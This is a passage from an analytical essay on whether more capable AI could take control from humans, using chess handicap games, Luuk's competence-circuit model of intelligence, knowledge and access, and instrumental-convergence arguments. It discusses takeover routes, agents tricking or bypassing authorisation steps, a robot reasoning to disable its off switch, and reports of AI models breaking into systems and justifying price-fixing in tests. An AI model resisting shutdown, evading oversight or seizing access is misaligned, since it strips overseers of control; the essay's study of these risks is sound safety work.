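In March 2026, the chess programmer Whittington objected in *Queen for Knight challenge* that fast games prove nothing, because people make silly mistakes when short of time. Kaufman replied that longer time limits would lower Leela's rating by several hundred points.

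Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event on 29 November 2025 in which the human players had 90 minutes each and could win prize money. At rook odds, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 71 percent. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a 155-point advantage over its opponents, whose ratings averaged 2166, so Leela's performance rating was 2321. In fast games against top-50 grandmasters, also at rook odds, its performance rating was 2909.

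Whittington was right that fast games make the engine look stronger, by nearly 600 points in this comparison. But the engine kept an advantage when people had time to think. Leela played fast, on two graphics cards in Kaufman's home, with up to a dozen games running on one card at once. Nobody who started a rook ahead beat it with an accuracy below 97 percent, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at this time limit an opponent would need a rating of about 2400 for an even match at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds.

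The latest grandmaster results come from a public challenge in March 2026, in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games against strong players, with three minutes per side, so the organisers added a second per move. Several grandmasters still failed to win the $300 prize. Xiong won it by 20 points to 14, after a losing record on his first day. He said that playing many earlier games at full queen odds had helped.

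### What this did to the first experiment

titotal's rapid rating on Lichess was 1600. Scoring 90 percent against Stockfish without a queen means that Stockfish played like someone rated about 1220 on that scale. By the end of 2024, Leela Chess Zero put its own queen-odds engine at 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit. Even at 2000, the formula predicts that a 1600 player would score about 9 percent, not 90. This is only a rough comparison, because titotal gives no time limit for the Stockfish games and a player with unlimited time would do better.

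The experiment badly underestimated how well a skilled player can do when a queen down. Stockfish is good at chess, but its developers built it to find the best move against a perfect opponent, and titotal tested it on a different task. titotal partly recognized this, remarking that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds by choosing traps that suit the opponent. Similarly, when a capable AI fails at an unfamiliar task, another AI might still succeed. Leela's results could also improve, since it uses a general model of human players and could learn the habits of a particular one.

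titotal's broader claim survives. Benjamin is far weaker than any top engine at ordinary chess, and he still wins nearly every game with an extra queen and ten minutes. For any given gap in skill there is a handicap that is too large, but it is larger than the Stockfish games suggested, and nobody knew how large until someone trained an engine for the purpose.

### Reasons chess may understate what ability buys

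A chess player who starts without a queen can gain one only by promoting a pawn, and cannot recruit the opponent's pieces or invent new ones during the game. Cortés, by contrast, recruited most of his army in Mexico. A machine that started with very little could likewise try to earn money, recruit people or develop better tools, and greater ability would help it do all of these.

Both chess players can also see the whole board, and both know that they are playing. People supervising a machine might not realise that they were in a contest with it until it had already gained a lot, and by then their lead in resources could be much smaller.

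Chess players also take turns, so Leela's speed saves it time on the clock but doesn't let it make ten moves while its opponent considers one. If people play several hundred rating points worse with three minutes than with ninety, even with strict turns, a machine that could act many times before anyone responded might gain a considerably larger advantage from its speed.

### Reasons chess may overstate it

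A computer can play a whole game of chess in seconds, and there is no doubt about who won. Leela's developers could therefore have it play hundreds of thousands of practice games with a piece missing. No machine could practice taking over a country that often against realistic opponents, and real experiments are slow. The chess networks that imitate human players also learned from huge collections of recorded games. A machine could learn from the many records of people falling for fraud, but there are no records of governments responding to an AI that is trying to seize power.

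The rules of these contests also forbid the human players to use a computer, and the organisers watch for cheating. Another contributor to the thread with Whittington pointed out that the handicap engines cannot win or even draw unless the human makes a mistake. An amateur with an extra rook and Stockfish's advice would almost certainly beat Leela. People facing a dangerous machine would be free to use other AI systems, which would not have to be as clever as the machine if people kept a large lead in resources. Those systems would have to be trustworthy, however, and a chess player using Stockfish does not face the risk that it is secretly helping Leela.

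People trying to keep control of AI may need only to avoid losing. In the thread that Kaufman started, Pablo Restrepo, an amateur rated about 2080 on Lichess, describes playing 14 fast games at rook odds, of which he lost nine and drew five. In one draw he locked the position with his pawns and spent most of the 125 moves shuffling his king between two squares, and Leela could not break through. In Jerusalem, people won 5 and drew 8 of the 31 games at rook odds. A deadlock with AI would help only if it left people in charge, and a machine that was still learning or spreading would benefit from the delay.

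The size of the handicap is harder to translate from chess to the real world. Without its queen, Leela still has 30 of its 39 points of material, or about three-quarters, whereas a machine confined to one data centre would have a minute fraction of the world's resources. But people could not use all of their resources at once. An army that did not know which building to surround would sit idle, as titotal's extra rook did in the corner while Stockfish won back the lead.

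## Models that separate intelligence, knowledge and access

In a handicap chess game, a player's skill is clearly separate from the pieces on the board. Outside chess, people often use "intelligence" to mean both skill and resources. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, tried to separate the two in *AI as Normal Technology*, a widely read 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and see it as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

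### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the popular picture of species lined up on a scale of intelligence, with AI somewhere beyond humans. They think that intelligence is poorly defined across species, can't be measured on a single scale, and is the wrong thing to measure. In a passage quoted in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critique by the AI Futures Project, they say that power is at stake, which they describe as "the ability to modify one's environment". They therefore split intelligence into capability and power. For example, a program that can design a bridge has a capability, but the bridge won't be built until someone with land, money and steel uses the design.

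Human power has grown enormously since the invention of farming, while human brains have changed little. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this growth to tools. In a guide to their essay AI as Normal Technology, published in their newsletter of the same name, they say that human intelligence is special because people have mastered their tools, including AI, so better AI improves human abilities too. They conclude that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and that advanced AI would not make human labour superfluous. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises their alternative, in which working with AI and controlling it make up a growing share of people's work.

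A tool adds to the power of whoever controls it, so counting AI among humanity's tools assumes that people will stay in control. People who use the gorilla comparison dispute that assumption, but Narayanan and Kapoor also defend it separately. They say that many of the limits on an AI's power are outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, an AI that suddenly became much more intelligent would still have the same passwords, budget and legal rights.

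The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, answers the complaint that "more intelligent than humans" is meaningless by citing a half-serious 2017 paper. In it, Garfinkel and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. Size, like intelligence, has many dimensions, and it is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet clearly is. This is a good reply to the complaint about definitions. It doesn't affect the point about power, since a pilot controls a jumbo jet despite being smaller than it.

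In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan distinguishes three limits on human ability. Chess players are limited by how much they can calculate, writers by something intrinsic to writing, and medical researchers by what people know so far. More computing power directly removes only the limit on calculation, and Narayanan thinks most tasks aren't like chess.

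On this basis, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. It says the best pundits would have seemed to mark the limit of forecasting in 1980, but superforecasters later surpassed them, and teams with better software then surpassed individual superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never thought the limit was fixed, because better polls and training improve everyone's forecasts.

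Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that AI forecasters have come close to the best humans and are improving rapidly. It says that it should be clear within a year or two whether they level off. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that even if they do, forecasting may be one of the few tasks with a ceiling near human ability. Nobody can become superhuman at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck, but that isn't evidence of a similar limit in programming. AGI Friday is right that forecasting is a poor test of whether AI can far surpass humans at other tasks.

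### The argument from slow experiments

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because mistakes on real roads hurt people and developers could expand their tests only gradually. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy also requires experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up these experiments rapidly.

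The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay in developing self-driving cars came from AI's inefficient learning. This argument works for driving, which millions of people already knew how to do, but less well for discoveries. Researchers who want to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years have to wait five years, however much they learn from each patient.

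In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk (2026), a scientist at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, builds a formal model around the time it takes to test ideas. Luuk cites an estimate of 10³³ possible drug-like molecules. Chemists need days or weeks to make one, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. Even a brilliant guess has to go through these steps. Physicists, similarly, predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012.

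Luuk also asks why Archimedes did not discover relativity. Archimedes was probably as brilliant as Einstein, but he had no algebraic notation, no calculus and no precise measurements of the speed of light. On a scale from prehistoric knowledge at step 0 to relativity at step 1,000, Luuk puts Archimedes at about step 150 and Einstein at about step 950. Archimedes could not have covered the remaining steps in one lifetime, however intelligent he was.

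A machine would start much closer to Einstein's position than to Archimedes', and it might not need to discover anything. Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico with weapons that Europeans already had. The slowness of experiments protects people only from machines that need new physical knowledge to take control.

### The competence circuit

Luuk calls his model the competence circuit. It has three quantities, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

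- Intelligence (I) is skill at choosing hypotheses that turn out to be right. To compare two systems, a tester gives them the same knowledge and computing budget, asks each for a ranked list of hypotheses, and counts how many pass an experiment, with more weight for those near the top.
- Knowledge (K) is the relevant, usable information a system has. At the start this includes any web page it can already open, but not the result of an experiment nobody has run or a file it would have to steal.
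- Access (C) is the set of actions a system can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical reach. Luuk calls this "control", hence the C.

Unlike the Legg–Hutter score, this definition of intelligence excludes whatever a system already knows. Luuk then adds up three routes to an effect on the world:

impact = IKC + KC + C

The first term covers new discoveries that a system can act on, such as an unknown flaw in a program that it can exploit. The second covers following a known procedure, which takes knowledge and access but little intelligence. The third covers access alone. For example, a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits a police state can do enormous harm without understanding economics or public health.

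Luuk chose this form to satisfy four assumptions, which he calls axioms:

1. Knowledge limits what intelligence can achieve.
2. Access limits what knowledge can achieve, so a system that cannot act or communicate has almost no effect on the outside world.
3. Access can produce large effects without much understanding.
4. Good procedures can take the place of intelligence.

Multiplication accounts for the first two, because a product is zero if any factor is zero. The separate terms KC and C account for the others.

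The formula can also be written as C × (1 + K + IK), so doubling access always doubles the impact. With full knowledge, raising intelligence from 0 to 1 only raises the impact from 2C to 3C, but the size of that increase depends on the weights Luuk chose. If the first term were 1,000 × IKC, the formula would still satisfy all four axioms, and intelligence would matter far more than anything else for a system with full knowledge. Luuk says the sum is an accounting device and not a calibrated law, so it can't show which of the three quantities matters most.

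It also counts any effect as impact, whether or not anyone wanted it. A toddler in the control room of a power station has a great deal of access and might cause a blackout across a city, but could not govern the city. Losing control to a machine the way gorillas lost it to humans would involve more than a large accident.

### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

The sum describes a single moment, so Luuk adds a sequence of conditions to describe how a catastrophe could develop. He uses "fast" to mean minutes to a couple of weeks and "slow" to mean months to years.

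1. A superintelligent agent exists.
2. It either has enough knowledge to cause a catastrophe or does not.
3. If it does not, it gets the missing knowledge quickly.
4. It quickly turns that knowledge into enough access to cause a catastrophe.
5. Enough knowledge and access together make it able to cause one.
6. It quickly uses that ability to do so.

There are three typical routes. In the first, dangerous equipment already exists, and the agent only has to get past a thin barrier, such as a single password. The second is entirely digital, so the agent can learn by trial and error at computer speed. The third requires new physical technology, and Luuk thinks this route would usually fail at the third condition because the experiments would take too long.

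This helps locate disagreements. Someone who fears engineered nanotechnology and someone who fears stolen passwords both expect a fast catastrophe, but evidence of laboratory delays should reassure only the first. Luuk assumes the sixth condition holds and studies whether the others could.

He also notes that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a catastrophe could still happen slowly or by accident if one of them fails. The gorilla comparison does not require speed either. People took many thousands of years to gain power over gorillas, and the slow pace did not help the gorillas. A slow loss of control would give people more time to respond than a fast one, and they could use that time in ways gorillas could not, but they would still have to notice the loss and act.

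### How much faster the more intelligent agent can be

To measure what intelligence adds, Luuk imagines an agent with a pool of hypotheses, of which a share r are productive, meaning that testing them leads to progress. With probability b, the agent deliberately picks a productive one. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of success on each test is therefore

p = b + (1 − b)r

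An agent with this chance needs 1/p tests per success on average. If every test takes the same time, an agent with a higher value, b1, is faster than one with a lower value, b2, by a factor of

M = (b1 + (1 − b1)r) / (b2 + (1 − b2)r)

Luuk sets b at 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for what he calls a regular agent.

| Share of productive hypotheses (r) | Tests per success, superintelligence | Tests per success, regular agent | Speed advantage (M) |
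|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Close to 0 | 1.11 | 10 | 9 |

As r approaches zero, lucky guesses disappear and M approaches b1/b2, which is 9 here. The advantage grows only because the regular agent gets slower, since the superintelligence needs about one test per success throughout.

Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff. If the remaining problems are easy, intelligence hardly helps, because anyone could solve them. If they are hard, intelligence helps a lot, but hard problems in the physical world also tend to need slow experiments, so an AI could have a big advantage over people and still make slow progress.

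### The simulation

Luuk tested the formula with simulated agents. Each agent faces 100 yes-or-no switches that stand for hypotheses about the world. Flipping a switch raises or lowers a score, depending partly on how other switches are set. The agent can test some hypotheses only after it has confirmed others, and most scenarios add hypotheses that never change the score. An agent finishes when it has made all the improvements it can find.

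In the first two of the six scenarios, the agent begins with 70 percent of the switches settled, and in the other four with 10 percent. A digital test takes 1 unit of time and a physical test takes 100. Two scenarios add ten authorisation steps, such as a second person's approval, at the hypotheses that open up the most others. Luuk ran five levels of intelligence 100 times in each scenario, making 3,000 runs. The table gives average finishing times for three of the levels.

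| Scenario | Regular agent (b = 0.1) | Superintelligence (b = 0.9) | Perfect agent (b = 1) | Superintelligence's advantage over regular agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no useless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 times |
| Most knowledge available, many useless hypotheses | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 times |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times |
| Digital with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 times |
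| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times |
| Physical with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 times |

Even the perfect agent needed 902 units of time in the physical scenario, against 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk takes this as support for the argument from slow experiments. But both times correspond to about nine tests, and Luuk had set physical tests to take 100 times as long as digital ones, so the difference mostly reflects that assumption.

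Slow tests also did not reduce the superintelligence's relative advantage, which was 8.9 times in the physical scenario and 8.6 times in the digital one. If a unit of time is an hour, each physical test takes about four days. The regular agent then finishes in a year and the superintelligence in about six weeks. Six weeks gives people much longer to notice than the ten hours of the digital scenario, but anyone competing with the machine to make the same discovery would still finish far behind.

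In Luuk's scenario, authorisation steps cut the digital advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8. Adding the same delay to two times reduces the ratio between them. If one person needs 10 minutes for an errand and another needs 90, an hour's wait for both changes the times to 70 and 150 minutes, and the faster person's lead falls from 9 times to about 2. The superintelligence still finished first, taking 51.5 units with authorisation steps, while the regular agent took 90.3 without them.

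The simulation's authorisation steps only cause delay, and every agent that waits gets through. Real authorisation steps can be more restrictive, because a person can refuse, or less restrictive, because an agent might trick the person or bypass the step.

In the simulation, limiting intelligence slows an agent more than requiring authorisation does. Reducing b from 0.9 to 0.1 made the agent 8.6 times slower in the digital scenario and 8.9 times slower in the physical one, while adding authorisation steps made the superintelligence only 4.9 and 1.9 times slower. Luuk discusses this objection and still prefers limits on access and knowledge, for practical reasons that are sensible but don't come from the simulation. Luuk argues that nobody could reduce the intelligence of a system that was improving itself within days, and that if progress were slow enough to allow it, the other limits would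 have time to work too. A less intelligent system would also be less useful, so its developers would resist the change, and a rival might build the more intelligent one anyway.

### Where the ceiling comes from

The maximum advantage of 9 follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence, b, as a probability, which can't exceed 1. A regular agent that picks well one time in ten can therefore never be more than ten times slower than any other agent, however intelligent. In the simulation, a superintelligence and a perfect agent differed by only 2 to 12 percent, which Luuk describes as near-saturation. But raising b from 0.9 to 1 is an increase of about 11 percent, so a much larger difference was hardly possible.

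The ceiling also depends on how good the weaker agent is. Luuk included agents with b values of 0.009 and 0.0009, for which the ceilings are 100 and 1,000. In the physical scenario, the superintelligence was 55 times faster than the first and 82 times faster than the second. Luuk says the bound holds regardless of a task's difficulty, but this is true only if difficulty doesn't change b. A regular agent in the simulation picks a productive hypothesis on purpose one time in ten, even if only one hypothesis in a million is productive. But human researchers' guesses get worse as problems get harder. On a problem that no one has solved in a century, their b may be close to zero, and the ratio would then have no useful limit.

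Greater intelligence in the simulation also cannot improve the tests, each of which checks a single hypothesis and takes a fixed time. In reality, clever people often succeed by designing a better experiment. Someone looking for one faulty part among 1,024 would need about 512 tests on average if they checked the parts individually. If a single test can show which half contains the fault, 10 tests are enough. With a million parts, the numbers are about 500,000 and 20, so the advantage grows with the size of the problem.

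Luuk accepts that fixing the time per test is the simulation's strongest assumption. He replies that a new kind of test is itself a hypothesis, and someone has to check it against reality at the old speed. This is true, but that check is needed only once. Suppose an agent needs nine physical tests, and the first two produce an instrument that makes the rest ten times faster. It finishes in 2 × 100 + 7 × 10 = 270 units instead of 900. The regular agent takes 8,753 units, so the advantage is about 32 times, more than three times the supposed maximum. If the regular agent could borrow the instrument, most of the extra advantage would disappear.

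Self-improvement raises the same issue. Luuk says the simulation includes a small version of it, because confirming one hypothesis can open up others, but nothing an agent discovers ever raises its b. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) studies the feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. It finds that growth can head towards infinity at a definite date only if the time needed for each round rapidly approaches zero. If the first round takes a month and each later one takes half as long, infinitely many rounds fit into two months, but at most eight fit if every round includes a week-long test.

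This supports Luuk's emphasis on delay, but a minimum time per round does not guarantee slow progress. Eight rounds that each double a system's ability multiply it by 256, and the same analysis identifies a kind of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on outside limits instead and do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. They acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve it.

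### Work that needs no laboratory

Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, where he agrees that a machine could quickly acquire the knowledge it needed, because a test may take a fraction of a second and an agent can run many at once. This is a large exception, because AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and software. A computer can check a proof or run a program without waiting for cells to grow, and AI has used such quick checks to find flaws in Linux and to settle open problems in mathematics, such as the cycle double cover conjecture.

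Luuk answers that a theorem gives nobody physical power until someone builds something with it. That is a good answer for number theory, but a program that exploits a flaw in an operating system can immediately gain more access. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have already broken into outside systems during tests. In Luuk's terms, a break-in raises access and not intelligence, even when finding the way in took intelligence. This definition is consistent, but it makes intelligence look less important by not counting the access that intelligence helps gain.

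Luuk's remedy is to "put physics in the loop". A company could require a physical key or two people's approval before a person or machine can shut down part of a power grid. Employees could confirm each request through a separate channel, so that persuading or deceiving one of them would not be enough. He also recommends giving each system only the permissions it needs and keeping dangerous knowledge in separate places.

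The AI Futures Project agrees that such measures are valuable while AI is close to human level. But it compares relying on them after that to using ordinary computer security against Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. A good password stops most criminals, but an agency with a state's resources can replace the target's phone. Spy agencies therefore also check whether their own employees are loyal, and the equivalent for AI is making sure that its goals are acceptable.

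Luuk concedes that limiting access would ultimately be futile if every complex system had a flaw that led to critical authority and a superintelligence could always find it. Only the machine's goals could then protect people. But he denies that this follows from superintelligence alone. The machine would also have to obtain the information and permissions to exploit the flaw, and act before defenders responded. Whether it could find a flaw and do these things depends on the particular system. He is right, so engineers have to test real systems to find out, because the simulation cannot show it.

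### Gorillas in the circuit

Separating intelligence, knowledge and access makes the gorilla comparison more precise. In the long period between the evolution of modern brains and human dominance, for example, people had the intelligence but little knowledge or access. In the example of Stephen Hawking and a cat that won't go into its carrier, Hawking has high intelligence and knowledge but almost no physical access. A machine that has read most of what people have written starts with a great deal of knowledge, so access is what people can most easily withhold.

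Gorillas had no say in whether humans built roads through their forest. Humans gained power over the forest by using intelligence and knowledge to make tools and organise themselves. The gorilla comparison is therefore largely a claim that intelligence leads to access. Luuk's sum takes access as given, and in his fourth condition he states that knowledge turns into access but doesn't explain how. His simulated agents search alone, with no opponent who might deceive them, block them or switch them off. The simulation therefore measures how fast an agent makes discoveries, but omits the contest that would decide whether people stay in control.

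An AI can also gain access because people grant it voluntarily. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and expects the boldest users to set the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures are misleading. They point to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing notes, and only about 12 percent asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two sides describe roughly the same period, so they disagree about how much access people have already granted. Luuk expects commercial pressure to increase that access, since customers want systems that can do more and every approval step slows those systems down.

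## Whether a more capable machine would seek control

A machine with enough access to take control might never try to. Surgeons could kill almost any patient on the operating table, but few patients worry about it, because surgeons have no reason to kill them. The gorilla comparison leaves out what goals a machine would have, and Ngo was least confident in his premises about goals.

### Dominance as a product of evolution

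The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made this objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Among our often violent primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals rise in the group and reproduce. But they say intelligence alone doesn't create a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. They add that AI systems never went through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

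Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, although males sometimes fight over them. The females are presumably about as intelligent as the males, so Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

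Elephants are a good counterexample to the idea that intelligent animals always want to be in charge. But rank within a group is different from how one species treats another. A herd of female elephants with no leader can still eat a farmer's whole crop in a night, and people did not clear the gorillas' forest to outrank them. The elephant example therefore counts against the claim that a more capable machine would want to rule for the sake of ruling, but a machine could also take control as a means to something else.

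Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, had already made a similar argument. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) accused pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and remarked that few of them imagine AI developing "along female lines". He addressed the animal comparison directly in *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 book extract in Popular Science. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote, and he likened expecting AI to treat people as people have treated animals to expecting jet planes to seize our cattle because they now fly better than eagles.

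Pinker also rejects stories in which an AI follows an instruction too literally, such as flooding a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He says an AI clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant. This fits badly with his other argument, that being smart is different from wanting something. If that is true, a machine could understand exactly what people meant and still do something else, just as tax lawyers often know what a legislature intended and look for a loophole anyway.

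### The chess robot that protects its off switch

Nick Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence does not determine goals. His orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. An AI could be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. But he draws the opposite conclusion about safety. Counting sand, like most other projects, takes time, energy and equipment, so AIs with very different final goals would have reasons to stay in operation and gather resources. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence.

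In *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) argued that even a robot whose only goal is to play chess would copy itself onto other machines, try to steal resources and resist being turned off, unless its designers were very careful. He later summarized the point about being turned off in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

Suppose the robot's only goal is to play as many games as possible. It has time for 1,000 more, but there is a 50 percent chance that its owner will switch it off after 100. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 550 games. If it disables the switch, which takes as long as 10 games, it can expect 990. The robot therefore does better by disabling the switch, even though it has no survival instinct.

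A different situation can reverse the answer. If an owner who caught the robot tampering would dismantle it before it played again, tampering would be worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught were below about 44 percent. If the robot valued respecting its owner's wishes more than 440 extra games, it would leave the switch alone even if it were certain not to be caught.

Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive". He notes that most people file tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. They file because not filing would cause trouble for almost anything else they want to do. The example is a good answer to Zador and LeCun because it shows that an aim can be widespread without being a product of evolution.

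Stuart Russell made a similar reply in an online debate about the Scientific American article. According to the excerpt in Parlons Futur, he described a robot with no emotions, desire for power or survival instinct, whose only goal was to fetch coffee. It would still have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not fetch coffee once off. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun answered that this reason disappears once the coffee arrives. He also thought that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

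Bostrom had also considered limited goals. An AI that wanted to make exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check its count over and over, without ever stopping. But he says this holds only if the extra checking uses up nothing the AI cares about. If it cared even slightly about wasting electricity, it would stop after a few checks. LeCun's answer is therefore fairly convincing for errands such as fetching coffee, but less so for jobs with no natural end, such as running a company. Those are also the jobs for which people would most want a very capable machine.

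### A theorem about "most" goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues put the argument into mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; final version 2021). They describe the world as a set of states, such as the positions in a game, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and a perfect agent collects as much reward as it can. They then ask what we could expect a perfect agent to do if we did not know its reward function.

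"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. It measures an agent's power in a given state as the reward a perfect agent could get from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is shut down for good stays in one state forever and gets 1/2 per step on average. An agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there gets 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With nine states to choose from, it would get 9/10.

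The theorem also requires a symmetry condition. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and each option on the left has its own match on the right. The right side then "contains a copy" of the left, and may also have extra options. Swapping the rewards of the paired states turns any reward function that makes left the better choice into one that makes right the better choice. Right is therefore the better choice for at least as many reward functions as left, and for more if its extra options are useful.

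Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" to mean most of the ways of assigning one set of rewards to the states. They list every assignment and count how many favour each action. For example, suppose an agent can shut down, or stay on and settle in room A or room B. It cares only about where it ends up, and the rewards to assign are 1, 2 and 3.

| Reward for shutdown | Reward for room A | Reward for room B | Best choice |
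|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six arrangements, and shutting down is best in two. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, shutting down would be best in only 1 percent of the arrangements. Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. If the player dies immediately, the game ends in a single state, while a surviving player can reach thousands of others. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

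Power in this sense can be harmless. In a room with a vase, a perfect agent would tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it removes options. Turner and colleagues also suggest that perfect agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they call this a conjecture and say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power away from anyone else. Their theorems cover only perfect agents in finite worlds. They also count every arrangement of rewards equally, although they acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

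### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that these arguments show much less than they need to. Power would help with many goals, but an agent might still not pursue it. An agent that did pursue power might not engage in what Thorstad calls "catastrophic goal pursuit", which means pursuing it so far that people permanently lose theirs. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

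The usual informal argument starts from the claim that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad expects some misalignment, but a system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned without threatening anyone. A catastrophe would require a system that gave little weight to people losing all power, or one that valued something else enough to outweigh that loss.

Thorstad thinks the known failures are much milder than this. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He notes that many such examples involve very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

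This is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and act differently on a task. Anthropic reports that during a business simulation, its model Claude Fable 5 justified taking part in price-fixing, which it had previously called unethical.

Thorstad's case against the theorem is stronger. He points out that avoiding shutdown is different from trying to disempower people. An agent that wanted to save the whales would also do better by staying on. The theorem supports the claim that agents with dangerous goals would be hard to switch off, but it does not show that agents would have such goals.

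He also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland had ten states and there were still only rooms A and B outside, Dreamland would contain the best state in 10 of every 12 arrangements. By the theorem's way of counting, most agents would go there, so the danger would be easy to fix. If a sensible agent would instead see Dreamland as just another way of being off, as someone could object, then the number of states does not predict what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown has the same problem.

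Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging an agent's values shows little about how the agent is likely to turn out. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Being able to swap the values he gives to the two outcomes does not mean he nearly became a robber. There are also many more ways to harm her than to help her, but listing blackmail and murder among them does not make him more likely to choose one. Similarly, an AI's training determines its goals, and Thorstad thinks a superintelligence would need far less than perfect training to see that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

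He is right that counting reward functions cannot replace evidence about training, but his optimism about training also needs evidence. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is correct, a superintelligence could understand that people think it should shut down and still not care.

### When total power is within reach

The best answer to Thorstad comes from another philosopher, Tarsney (2025), whose *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* replies to an earlier version of the critique. Tarsney finds "a non-trivial grain of truth" in instrumental convergence but agrees that it often predicts little. He treats an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. He proves that, on several versions of this definition, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose greater power.

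Many pairs of situations, however, cannot be ranked this way. An agent that likes nearly every outcome mostly wants the power to prevent the few it hates, while one that dislikes nearly every outcome wants the power to bring about the few it likes. If one action offers protection and another offers opportunity, nobody can predict which an agent would choose without knowing something about its goals.

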